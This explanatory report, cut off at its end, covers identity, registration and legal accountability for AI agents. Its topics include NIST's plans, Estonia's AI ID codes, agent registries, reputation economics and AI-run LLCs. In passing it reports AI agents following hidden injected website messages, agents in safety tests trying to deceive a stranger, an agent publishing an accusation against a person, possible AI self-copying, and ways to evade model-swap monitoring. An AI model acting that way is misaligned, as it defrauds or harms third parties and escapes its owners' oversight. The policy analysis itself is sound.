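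NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. It argues that firms can do much of this now, with short-lived tokens that work only for a particular service and purpose. This is harder for consumers' agents, because a shop has almost no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

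NIST's project is still at the planning stage. Its concept paper, published on 5 February 2026, proposed a demonstration using commercially available technology. The demonstration would lead to a practical guide, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Shaping the future of AI security*. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on NIST's plans.

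In September, NIST (2026) finalised more general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Booth's blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October. By mid-November NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of the comments but was still asking for more. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, says the feedback will inform a draft project description. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) A firm that wants to issue credentials to its agents today must therefore choose among existing standards without NIST's guide.

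Those standards vary in how well they suit agents. Otsuka and colleagues rated only one of ten standards, regulations and guidelines as ready for use with agents, a group of program identity specifications that includes SPIFFE. They rated five as partial solutions, including OAuth, MCP and A2A. They judged SAML, an older login standard, unsuitable because it assumes a person is using a web browser. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results, but they fit the packaging example, where proving which program is calling is easier than proving what it may sign.

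The survey identifies five gaps that no current technology or regulation fills. One is the chain of delegation. The other four are proving what an agent intends, confirming that a credential is being used by the agent it was issued to, monitoring agents across an organisation, and paying for the checks when there are very many agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) also lists delegated authority among the long-term questions.

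If a firm blocks every agent that lacks an official credential, Otsuka and colleagues expect some employees to move their agents to personal accounts, where the firm can't monitor them. The packaging firm's warehouse manager, who set up an agent with a personal subscription, might do this. NIST's advice to make the secure method easy would help here too, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that lowering the requirements is a good solution, because it also lets in agents that the firm should keep out.

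### An order can pass every check and still be wrong

Suppose the agent orders $450 of boxes when the warehouse already has a year's supply. The owner signed the delegation, the agent holds the key and the price is within the limit, so the supplier accepts. The owner never wanted the boxes, but the supplier could not have learned that from the credential.

Manipulation is just as hard to detect. If PA-7 starts to follow a hidden message on a website, its key and tokens remain valid. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area in some processors, wouldn't help much. It can prove to an outsider which code it is running, but the message changes what the agent reads without changing its code, so the proof would still be correct.

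Some researchers have proposed monitoring an agent's behaviour as well as checking its identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe "agent behavioural contracts", which attach rules to an agent's identity record and can shut the agent down if it breaks one. This could catch an agent that starts sending customer files to a stranger. But an agent persuaded to buy overpriced tape for $450 breaks no rule unless the firm has written one covering the price of tape.

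Otsuka and colleagues consider the inability to verify intent the most fundamental gap, and wonder whether cryptography can ever close it. A credential can still be useful without proving intent. A $500 limit on a company card restricts what a dishonest employee can spend, though it doesn't show whether an employee is honest. The firm's credential works the same way, as long as suppliers or the firm's own vault enforce its limits. The agent can then commit the firm to no more than $500 an order and $2,000 a month, whether it misread its instructions, followed a stranger's or ignored the owner's.

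This protection is weaker against harm that isn't financial. A spending limit would not have prevented the blog post about Scott Shambaugh, and a credential that lets an agent publish posts can't easily exclude unfair ones. The firm could require a person to approve each post, but this would mean more approval prompts.

A credential may also have more than one user. Someone who copies an agent and its private key can run hundreds of copies, all of which would pass the supplier's checks as PA-7. Tying the key to a protected environment on one piece of hardware makes this harder, though Otsuka and colleagues warn that people can replicate these environments on other machines. A shared spending total makes the copies fairly harmless to the packaging firm. They would do more damage in an online vote or reputation system, where each copy might count separately.

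### Has someone changed the model?

An agent's credential can include facts about its abilities. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a medical website and can read text but not watch video. The website has no record of this limitation, so it gives the agent a patient's full records, including a specialist's video assessment, and the agent makes a diagnosis without watching the video. A credential that stated the limitation could have prompted the website to request a human review. But if someone later replaced the agent's model, the signature on the credential would still be valid even though the statement might no longer be true.

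One proposed solution is to put a hash of the model in the agent's identity record, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* criticises Huang and colleagues' version because nothing checks that the model now running is the one that produced the hash. The system relies on an outside issuer, and an attacker who took over that issuer could get it to approve a different model.

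*Who is the 'I' in AI?* therefore adds a behavioural fingerprint, a record of how the agent performs over time. A verifier compares the agent's current performance with what its registered model should produce, and a mismatch suggests that someone has swapped the model. The comparison doesn't depend on the issuer, so it could expose a swap that the issuer had approved. The paper supports this with a formal proof that relies on stated assumptions about cryptography and the system. It also works through a case of one agent impersonating another, and argues that its check would flag a swapped model that Huang and colleagues' system would accept.

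How well such a check works depends on how much behaviour the verifier can observe. Suppose the packaging agent normally finds the cheapest suitable supplier in 90% of orders. If it did so in only 140 of its next 200 orders (70%), the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If it did so in 16 of its next 20 (80%), the evidence of a change would be weak, because an unchanged agent would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time. An agent that places a few orders a week would need months to build a useful record, but a replacement model could sign a contract on its first day.

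A careful attacker could also choose a model that behaves normally almost all the time. If the model favoured a dishonest supplier in one order out of 200, its success rate would fall from 90% to 89.5% at most, far too little to notice. Honest changes could also shift the agent's results even though the model was the same, for example if the firm rewrote the agent's instructions or its suppliers changed their prices.

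Otsuka and colleagues describe another method, a protocol called SVIP, which uses a model's internal calculations to produce evidence that a particular model generated a particular answer. This could detect a swap from a single answer, without waiting for 200 orders. But it would not show that the model's reasoning was sound, since the original model can also follow a hidden message.

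## Can a register of AI agents work if some never register?

A credential helps a supplier only if the agent presents one. With a register, the supplier could look up the agent even after its owner had deleted it. The packaging supplier needs only a short entry showing that PA-7 signed the $24,000 contract and which firm is responsible for PA-7.

Someone has to make that entry first. An owner who has given an agent sensible limits will probably register it if asked, but one who has lost track of the agent or plans to cheat probably won't. Four recent designs deal with this problem in different ways.

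### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes". The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes agents that act for people, companies or other organisations within set limits. An owner might let an agent view data but not change it, or prepare payments only below a certain sum, like the packaging firm's $500 limit.

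Estonia wants to extend to AI agents the system through which Estonians already authorise others to act for them online, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, was writing in a personal capacity. He disagrees with Bloomberg's headline that Estonia would "grant AI bots legal rights", and says the country isn't now aiming to give agents new rights or legal personhood.

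By October the draft bill no longer let companies register agents and limited each person to one, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). A shared register would link the agent's code to that person, and authorities could check on whose behalf the agent was acting. Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. The packaging firm could not register PA-7 under these rules. Its warehouse manager might register PA-7 as a personal agent, but the entry would then name the manager, and the supplier needed the firm's name.

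Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and warned that the draft could be dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need a way to log in and sign that was as strong as an Estonian ID card. Otherwise an attacker who couldn't break into someone's ID card might take over their agent instead. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, but the cabinet still approved a bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026).

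Public services would also need a way to use the codes. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) is working on this in a €1 million project that runs until April 2028. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* explains that a service must be able to establish whom an agent represents and what it may do. RIA treats retrieving information, performing an action and giving a signature as separate permissions, so permission to compare prices would not allow an agent to sign a contract. If the bill passes soon, Estonians could have codes well before public services have agreed how to check them.

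### Three designs from outside government

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a single global register. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The version of 27 October is one person's submission and not a standard.

The design is based on the system for website names. Competing companies called registrars would enrol agents, and one organisation would keep the master record. The record would hold a permanent identifier, the enrolment date, whether the agent was still operating, and details of the keys that prove control of it. The identifier would be a string of 20 random consonants, so that nobody has a reason to hoard attractive ones. An agent could enrol without a human operator, and the rules forbid including an operator's contact details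 in the record.

Anyone could look up an agent. The packaging supplier would learn that it was dealing with the same PA-7 as last month, but not where to send an invoice. Registrars or other services that asked for the owner's name could keep it separately.

*ERC-8004: Trustless Agents* (De Rossi, Crapis and colleagues, 2025) specifies three registers for Ethereum, a public blockchain. Many computers keep this shared record, which makes past entries very hard to alter. In the first register, anyone with an Ethereum account can create a token for an agent. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. The second holds feedback from customers. The third holds the results of outside checks, for example by someone who has repeated the agent's work. Anyone can read all three, but an agent's owner need not give a real name.

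The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues set out in November 2026, requires a register. It ties each registered AI system to at least one identified person or company. It also attaches rules to the system that software checks whenever the agent acts, and these can include the law in force at that moment. In principle, such a rule could have stopped Claudius's onion deal even if no member of staff had remembered the Onion Futures Act.

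| Design | Who registers | What the record holds | Who can look | What happens to unregistered agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | Individuals, at first with one agent each | A code linked to a person | Authorities | Registration is optional |
| Agent Identity Registry System | Any agent, with or without a human operator | A permanent identifier, the agent's status and its keys | Anyone | Each business decides |
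| ERC-8004 | Anyone with an Ethereum account | A description, contact points, feedback and test results | Anyone | Each business decides |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | The people or organisations responsible for an AI system | The system, who answers for it and the rules it must follow | Governance of the registry is still an open question | Organisations should refuse them |

### Careful owners register first

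Suppose 1,000 AI agents buy from packaging suppliers. The owners of 900 have set sensible limits and the owners of the other 100 have not. A voluntary register opens, and 60% of the careful owners sign up but only 5% of the careless ones. The register then contains 545 agents, five of which have careless owners.

A supplier that finds an agent in this register can be fairly confident about it, since fewer than 1% of the entries are careless. But 95 of the 100 careless agents, the ones most likely to cause trouble, have no entry, so the register can't help the supplier find their owners. A missing entry is also a weak warning, because 360 of the 455 unregistered agents are careful. A supplier that turned away every unregistered agent would lose almost four careful customers for each careless one it avoided.

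If suppliers then begin to insist on registration, and 95% of both groups sign up, the register will contain 950 agents. Of these, 10% will be careless, the same proportion as in the whole population, so suppliers can no longer use registration to judge how careful an owner is. But the register will be far more useful for tracing, because it will identify the owners of 95 careless agents instead of five. A register that is a good mark of quality is therefore likely to be poor for tracing owners, unless someone inspects agents before they join.

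Some owners don't register their agents because they don't know they have any. Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organisations now use AI agents without approval and that directors are often unaware of it. They argue that directors ought to know, so ignorance would not excuse them if such an agent caused harm. Companies therefore have a reason to search for unapproved agents, but a warehouse manager who uses one through a personal subscription has good reason to keep quiet, because asking for approval might mean losing it.

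Agents with careful owners can also exceed their authority. The UK AI Security Institute is about as careful as an operator can be expected to be, yet agents in its tests still tried to deceive a stranger. The stranger could have learned whom to call from a register entry, but not how the agents would behave.

Voluntary schemes can also stay small even when nobody is trying to hide. Since 2017 Estonia has run a data tracker that shows people which state bodies have looked at their personal data. State agencies join voluntarily, and the tracker covers 22 databases, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). A bill would extend it to about 300, so after nine years the voluntary scheme has reached roughly 7% of the databases the government wants to include. Reluctance is probably not the only cause, because connecting a database takes technical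 work. But these agencies all belong to one small state with a strong digital tradition, whereas owners of AI agents have less in common with each other and more to lose by registering.

Few agents identify themselves today. Only one of the 30 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* signed its requests. Signed requests could make up a larger share of traffic than that if the one agent is especially popular, since the Index counts products rather than visits. But the Index covers well-known products, whose makers have reputations to protect, and agents that people assemble at home are probably even harder to recognise.

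### If sellers turned unregistered agents away

The usual answer is that registration needn't be compulsory if unregistered agents can't do anything useful. Banks would refuse them accounts, platforms would block them and suppliers would reject their orders. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy.

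This approach has an advantage over rules for AI developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider can register the agent or cut it off. But the agent still has to buy its boxes from a supplier, who can refuse it without knowing which model it runs on.

The supplier first has to notice that its customer is an agent. If PA-7 logs in with the owner's password through an ordinary browser, it looks like the owner. A ban on unregistered agents would catch agents that identify themselves and reward those that pretend to be human. Agents that identify themselves already risk being blocked. Amazon, for example, wanted Perplexity's assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it.

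A supplier could close this gap by asking every customer to prove they are a human or a registered agent. In Estonia, where people already use ID cards to log in and sign online, that might be a small nuisance. But a packaging supplier in Ohio would have to buy an identity-checking service and would lose customers who didn't want to use it. Human customers would therefore bear most of the burden of keeping out unregistered agents.

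The Ohio supplier can't expect a buyer's agent in Brazil to have an Estonian code, and if it refuses every agent from a country without a register, it loses those markets. It could accept foreign registers, but some countries might then register anyone for a fee and check nothing. Shipping has long had this problem because owners can register their vessels in countries with light rules. Drake would avoid it with a single worldwide register, but countries would have to trust whoever ran it.

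Some sellers will also accept orders from unregistered agents because they want the extra business. Suppose a supplier makes $40 on each paid order and loses $300 on each unpaid one. If one in 20 orders from unregistered agents goes unpaid, the supplier earns $760 on the other 19 and loses $300, for a profit of $460 on every 20 orders. It would lose money only if more than about 12% of the orders went unpaid.

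The calculation also leaves out everyone else's losses, such as the packaging firm's if a court holds it to the $24,000 contract. Sellers would take more care if they couldn't enforce a disputed order from an agent they hadn't looked up. This rule would be harsh on small sellers unless looking up an agent was quick and cheap.

Banks and card networks are better placed than shops to refuse unregistered agents, because there are far fewer of them and they already have to identify their account holders. But because they do, a payment through a bank usually leads to a person even when nobody has registered the agent. Registration would add more where no bank takes part, and banks can't enforce it there. For example, an agent can pay in cryptocurrency, sign a year's contract without paying anything, as the packaging agent did, or publish an accusation like the one against Scott Shambaugh.

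Agents without an owner would be the hardest to reach. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. They expect unregistered agents of this kind to contribute to broad economic instability if states are slow to act. It might work fairly well if companies that rent out computers refused to host unregistered agents, but a few willing hosts would be enough to defeat this, and some copies might run on computers without the owners' knowledge.

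An ownerless agent could register under both Drake's design and ERC-8004. It would then pass the check at any business that looked only for registration, even though there would be nobody to collect a debt from. A business that wants to be able to collect has to check whether the entry leads to a person or a company.

### Starting again under a new name

A register without names could still record how each agent had behaved. An agent with 200 paid orders would be a better risk than one with ten unpaid ones, but the owner of the second agent can delete it and register a new one with a clean record.

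Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem before AI agents existed. In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Players can see how others have behaved under their current names, but anyone can take a new name for free. Some players leave and new ones arrive, and players occasionally cheat by mistake.

If everyone trusted newcomers, a player could cheat, change names and find new victims who knew nothing about the cheating. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly at first, so that a good name is hard to replace. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying one's dues". They prove that, under their model's assumptions, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation.

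The packaging trade could work the same way. Suppose a supplier lets trusted customers take up to $450 of boxes on credit. If newcomers got the same credit, an owner could register an agent, take the boxes, leave the bill unpaid and register another agent the next day. Instead, the supplier makes new agents pay in advance and adds $50 to each of their first ten orders. Cheating isn't worthwhile because the owner would spend $500 in surcharges to get $450 of credit.

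Honest newcomers pay the $500 too, which is the social cost in the paper's title. The supplier can't spare them because it can't tell them from a cheat using a new name. The dues would also have to rise with the amount at stake. To protect a $24,000 contract, a supplier would need to impose more than $24,000 of dues, and hardly any new customer would accept that.

Under ERC-8004, a specification for registering AI agents on Ethereum, registration costs only a transaction fee, and creating another Ethereum account is practically free. The specification stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can open 500 more accounts and write 500 good reviews. De Rossi and colleagues acknowledge this and expect readers to count only feedback from reviewers they have reason to trust, but those reviewers then need reputations of their own. An owner can also transfer an agent's token to somebody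 else, and the feedback goes with it, so a fraudster could buy an agent with a good history.

Drake tries to make identities scarce by tying them to hardware. In the two strongest of the draft's five tiers, each identity needs its own device, either a security chip in a computer or a token such as a USB security key. The register would never accept the same device for a second identity, even after the first identity had been retired. This is the main reason for having one register, since with two, the same device could support an identity in each.

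If a security key costs $50, 1,000 false identities would cost $50,000. That should discourage fake reviews and rigged votes. It would do little to prevent a single large fraud, because a cheat who stood to gain $450 of boxes would still profit after throwing away a $50 key. The lower tiers give less protection. Agents on rented cloud servers would often fall into the "virtual" tier, where Drake does not claim that physical scarcity would limit how many identities the company running the servers could create. The lowest tier requires only software, and its identities could cost almost nothing to replace.

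Other designs tie each agent to a person or an established firm, because either is much harder to replace than a chip. If the packaging firm deleted PA-7 after the dispute and started PA-8, a supplier that could see the link to the firm would treat PA-8 with the same suspicion. Estonia's limit of one agent per person is an especially strong version, because people with damaged reputations can't create new legal identities for themselves. People could still lend their codes to others, perhaps for money. Tying agents to companies is weaker, since setting up a new company is cheap in many places. A supplier would have to check how long a company had existed and what it owned, as cautious suppliers already do.

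### What a register reveals, and to whom

Tying each agent to a person makes reputation work, but it also makes people's affairs easier to track. Vahtras's examples of how Estonians use agents include analysing emails, reviewing bank balances and buying flights. If every service checked the agent's code and the register logged the checks, the log would show where someone banked, shopped and travelled, even if the register held no emails or bank statements.

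Estonia's data tracker could help here, because it shows people who has looked at their data. It has already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to the justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, quoted in Daily Baltic. The expansion would include databases used by the police and the internal security service. People under surveillance would be told only after the proceedings had ended, so the tracker would be slow to expose misuse of an agent register in the cases that might worry people most.

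Leaving out the owner's name, as Drake does, protects people less than it seems to, because the identifier is permanent and designed to let other services attach an agent's history to it over many years. Once PA-7 has given one supplier a delivery address, that supplier knows which firm the identifier belongs to and can link the firm to anything others have published about the agent. Drake's draft provides for selective and pseudonymous disclosure, but that only helps if businesses accept it. Exposure is harder to avoid on Ethereum, where feedback is public and hard to remove. A competitor might use it to work out which suppliers the packaging firm used and when it changed them.

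Friedman and Resnick describe a way to keep reputations without exposing everything a person does. A trusted body would give each person one pseudonym for each area of activity, using encryption so that even it could not tell which pseudonym belonged to whom. The packaging firm's owner could have one for buying supplies and another for posting in online forums. A cheat could not get a second pseudonym for buying supplies, and a supplier could not connect the owner's buying pseudonym to the forum posts.

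This would suit small, frequent orders, where the threat of a bad reputation is usually enough. It wouldn't help a supplier who is owed $24,000 and needs a name and address to sue. The trusted body could keep the ability to identify the owner if a court ordered it, but then people would have to trust it not to use that power for anything else. The register's rules could reasonably require less identification when less is at stake, with a pseudonym for a $300 order and a named firm for a year's contract.

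Registration is also harder for some owners than others. A large company can assign staff to maintain its entries and buy a security key for each agent. A hobbyist with a home-made agent may not bother. Under Blycha and colleagues' design, somebody would have to draft the legal rules for each agent, which could be expensive for a firm that only wants to order boxes. Friedman and Resnick found the same drawback with entry fees, which allow newcomers who pay to be trusted at once but keep away people who expect to gain little from taking part. Drake's software-only tier lets small operators register cheaply, but they gain little if suppliers refuse to deal with that tier.

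Finally, the designs give very different powers to whoever runs the register. Drake's draft rules out an administrative "kill switch", so nobody could delete or revoke an agent's identity. If the governing body suspended a registrar, the agents enrolled there could move to another. This would prevent a government or a competitor from having the packaging firm's agent struck off, but it would also prevent a supplier the agent had cheated from doing so. The supplier would have to publish its complaint through another service and hope others read it.

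Blycha and colleagues instead include a "legal kill switch", which ends an agent's authority. It could stop a malfunctioning agent everywhere at once. But if every supplier, bank and platform refused unregistered agents, a mistaken entry in the registry could leave an honest firm's agent unable to buy anything until somebody corrected it. That firm would need a quick way to appeal to someone other than the registry's operator, and Blycha and colleagues leave open how the registry would be governed.

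## Can an AI agent already hold a company or an account, and which laws forbid it?

A register entry might help the packaging supplier collect $24,000 if it named a company, but not if it named an agent with no owner. Under current US law, an AI agent cannot own a company or hold a bank account in its own right, but it can fill in the forms to create both and then run them. One legal scholar argues that an agent could keep running a company after every human owner had left.

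### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company without direct instructions. As evidence, ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio, according to JBizNews. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a legal person whose owners, called members, don't normally have to pay its debts.

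CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the story first. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that, as far as the company knew, no AI agent had done this before. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Manfred also had a US bank account, a crypto wallet and an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the tax number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to businesses. Manfred could convert more than 30 cryptocurrencies. Conder built it to trade but had not yet added that feature. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes a post from Manfred's X account: "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent."

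Manfred needed a human to get its tax number (EIN). Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025), every applicant except a government body must name a "responsible party", a natural person with enough control over the company's money to direct its use in practice. Anyone applying online must also have a valid taxpayer number. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that Manfred applied online and got its EIN within seconds, so the form presumably included someone's personal taxpayer number.

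BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain companies and is enthusiastic about Manfred, but it says that either the form named a human, in which case Manfred does not legally control the company, or the form was inaccurate. Conder could not properly have solved this by lending his name and leaving Manfred in control of the money. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* excludes nominees from being responsible parties, meaning people who help set up a company but have little or no control over its assets.

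Ohio's company law leads to the same conclusion. Section 1706.16 of the Ohio Revised Code requires "one or more persons" to sign the document that creates an LLC. Chapter 1706 also requires members and managers to be persons, which includes individuals, companies and trusts but not software. An agent can still prepare and send the document for someone, much as tax software prepares a return. Claw Times (2026) states that a human has to co-sign the first filing, which fits Ohio law, but its claim that the LLC belongs to the agent itself does not.

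Opening the bank account also required a human, because banks must identify the people who own or control a company before they open an account for it. According to JBizNews, before Manfred registered the company, it posted a manifesto in which it claimed to have a bank account. If that order is right, the first account belonged to someone else, because a bank can't open an account for a company that doesn't exist yet.

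A person, or a company owned by people, was therefore almost certainly behind Aineko. It was most likely Conder, who already had a software company in Kent, Ohio, but none of these sources names the person on the tax form. A supplier might not be able to find out who it was. BlockEden.xyz expects Aineko to face questions under the Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law on reporting who owns companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from that reporting.

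### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern's plan for a company without members would remove the human afterwards. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), he argues that existing US law already allows this. If the packaging firm's owner wanted to set one up for PA-7, the steps would be:

1. The owner forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
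2. The owner adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs how an LLC works, under which the company does whatever PA-7 decides.
3. The owner transfers money and other property to the company.
4. The owner resigns as a member, and nobody replaces them.

PA-7 makes the decisions for a company that is a legal person, so in practice it can own things, make contracts and sue without becoming a legal person itself. The argument relies on people's freedom to choose the terms of their agreements. A contract can set a price at whatever a market index shows on Friday, and the parties must then pay that price even though none of them chose it. Bayern sees no reason why an operating agreement could not make a program's output binding in the same way.

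The last step is the most doubtful, because an LLC generally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.47*. The model act that many states have followed contains a similar rule. Bayern argues that the owner could cancel this rule in the operating agreement before resigning, because the model act does not list it among the rules an operating agreement cannot change. A variant avoids the problem by using two LLCs, each of which is the other's only member. Both companies then always have a member, although no human owns either.

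Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would interpret the statutes this way. The 90 days seem intended for finding a new member after the last one dies or leaves, and the legislators who allowed that time are unlikely to have also meant to allow companies without owners. A court might also question whether an operating agreement has any force once the company has no members left to agree to it. Bayern's side can reply that under the model act the agreement binds the company itself.

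Tax rules have since made the plan harder to carry out. When Bayern wrote, a company could name another entity as its responsible party. According to the National Law Review, the IRS has required an individual since it changed its instructions in December 2017. The IRS later stopped entities from using their own EINs to obtain more, so two LLCs that own each other can no longer serve as each other's responsible party to get EINs. The packaging firm's owner could get an EIN before resigning, but the company would then have 60 days to report a new responsible party and nobody to name.

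A company like this might therefore exist under state law and still have trouble with its taxes and its bank. That would matter less to one that held only cryptocurrency. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reasoning in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) but considered such companies dangerous. He expected them to do best in crime, and thought a state acting alone could do little about them, because companies can move to another state and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register.

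Gervais and Nay were more hopeful in a 2023 essay in *Science*, arguing that several states do not clearly bar an AI-run company and that giving an AI a legal form would give claimants something to sue. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, whose office registers companies, seems to disagree. Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports that she thinks an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

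Both could be right, because she was discussing who can start a company, and in Bayern's plan a human starts it. She was also raising questions for a state commission, not giving a legal ruling. No reported court decision has tested a company without members. Delaware's draft bill for AI-managed companies would settle part of this, but nobody had introduced it by 19 November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

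### One company per agent

Meow, a San Francisco company that provides business accounts through a partner bank, launched a service on 28 May 2026 that lets an AI agent form a company with a human owner and open an account for it in one conversation. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) presents the service as a way for each agent to have its own LLC, account and payment card.

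Meow still requires a human owner to prove their identity, which is the step that matters most to a creditor. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* explains that the agent sends its owner a link, and the owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. The Miami Herald therefore overstates the change when it describes the banks' insistence on a human signature as a lock that "just came off". In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder recounts how Delaware accepted an LLC that Claude had filed online. This contradicts the Secretary of State less than it appears to, because the LLC had a human owner whose identity Meow had already checked.

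Crawford (2026) argues in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* that each agent should have its own company. The publisher, Meow, earns business from every company that follows this advice. Crawford gives three reasons. Separate companies make it easy to see what each agent earns and spends. A customer who sues over one agent's mistake can normally recover money only from that agent's company. And a hijacked agent can empty only its own account.

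Suppose the packaging firm has $200,000 in the bank and moves PA-7 into a separate LLC with $1,500. If PA-7 follows a hidden message and starts paying a fraudster, the firm loses at most $1,500, even if nobody set a spending limit. This benefit doesn't come at the expense of anyone who trades with the firm.

The separate account wouldn't stop PA-7 from signing the $24,000 contract. But if PA-7 signed for the LLC, most of the loss would shift to the supplier, because the LLC would owe the money and have only $1,500 to pay it with.

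The firm could lose this protection by being careless. Crawford warns that courts may ignore the separation if an owner mixes the companies' money or trades under the wrong name. In the packaging example, the supplier had already filled 30 orders that the firm itself had paid for. If PA-7 kept using the same login and nobody told the supplier about the new LLC, the supplier could argue that it had dealt with the firm all along.

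Crawford doesn't recommend separate companies for everyone. A person with a single agent gains little from a second company, and identical agents that serve the same customers can share one. Separate companies may also not suit businesses with venture capital investors, who usually expect one corporation to hold the whole business.

The IRS issues only one EIN per responsible party per day, so forming many companies is also slower than Crawford's estimate of fifteen minutes per LLC suggests. Meow waits for the EIN before it submits the account application. An owner who wanted a company for each of 48 helpers would need at least 48 days. The IRS imposes the daily limit to treat taxpayers fairly, but the limit also slows anyone who wants to create companies in bulk and abandon them.

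### State bans on AI personhood

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", so it would also rule out personhood for a river like the Whanganui. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a "person" in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI and a long list of other things, including plants, weather and astronomical objects.

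Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for a ban, but a bill there also needs the Senate's approval to become law. Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further than the others. According to an official analysis for the Ohio Legislature, an AI could not own or control any property under the bill, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. Any attempt to appoint one would have no legal effect. The bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the current legislature's term on 31 December 2026.

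| State | Status | What it bars | Could software still run a company that a human owns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Personhood for AI | Yes |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Treating AI as a "person" under state law | Yes, if the company's named managers are persons |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Granting or recognising personhood for AI | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House | Personhood for AI | Probably |
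| Ohio | Bill | Personhood, owning property, managing a company | Only with a human manager in name |

The enacted laws would have made little difference to Manfred. They stop an AI from being a legal person, but Aineko is the legal person and Manfred only acts for it. For the same reason, they don't clearly prevent Bayern's plan. Ohio's bill comes closer to preventing these arrangements, because it covers the role of manager and similar roles, and it attributes an AI's assets to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. But a human manager who approved whatever Manfred proposed would probably comply with the bill.

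A ban in one state also has limited reach, because states generally leave a company's internal management to the state where it was formed. The packaging firm could form its LLC in Delaware and trade in Idaho. LoPucki predicted this problem, and it would become more pressing if Delaware passed its draft bill while its neighbours passed bans.

The sponsors mainly want to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming an AI. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican who sponsored Ohio's bill, wants a human to be liable for any harm. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, calls the proposals "common sense" but expects the industry to resist them.

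A state can stop defendants from blaming an AI without banning AI personhood. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue, for example, that the harm was unforeseeable. The law doesn't cover what an AI may own or whether it can become a legal person. Claimants can use the law today, whereas a personhood ban only prevents the recognition of AIs as legal persons, which no state has yet granted.

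Critics reply that the bans are too categorical. *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, which criticises the Ohio bill, points out that the power to sue and the duty to answer a lawsuit go together, so an AI that is not a person cannot be sued. It gives the hypothetical examples of an agent deployed anonymously and one that keeps running after its owner dies. Ohio's rule that an AI's assets belong to the responsible person would help a victim only if the victim could find that person or their estate.

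The letter goes too far in assuming that personhood is the only way to reach such an agent. Ohio could let a creditor claim an ownerless agent's money without calling the agent a person, much as courts already let claimants seize a ship. That would require a new procedure, though, and the bill's official analysis assigns such assets to someone.

A better argument against a permanent and total ban is that it rules out the parts of personhood that would help creditors. If a legislature split personhood up, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, an AI might have to answer for debts without gaining a right to vote or marry. Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, thinks AI managers are desirable only if they create more value than AI tools do. Nobody can settle by statute in 2026 whether they will, but a legislature can repeal a ban if they turn out to do so. For now, the bans' harms and benefits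 are both smaller than their critics and sponsors expect.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

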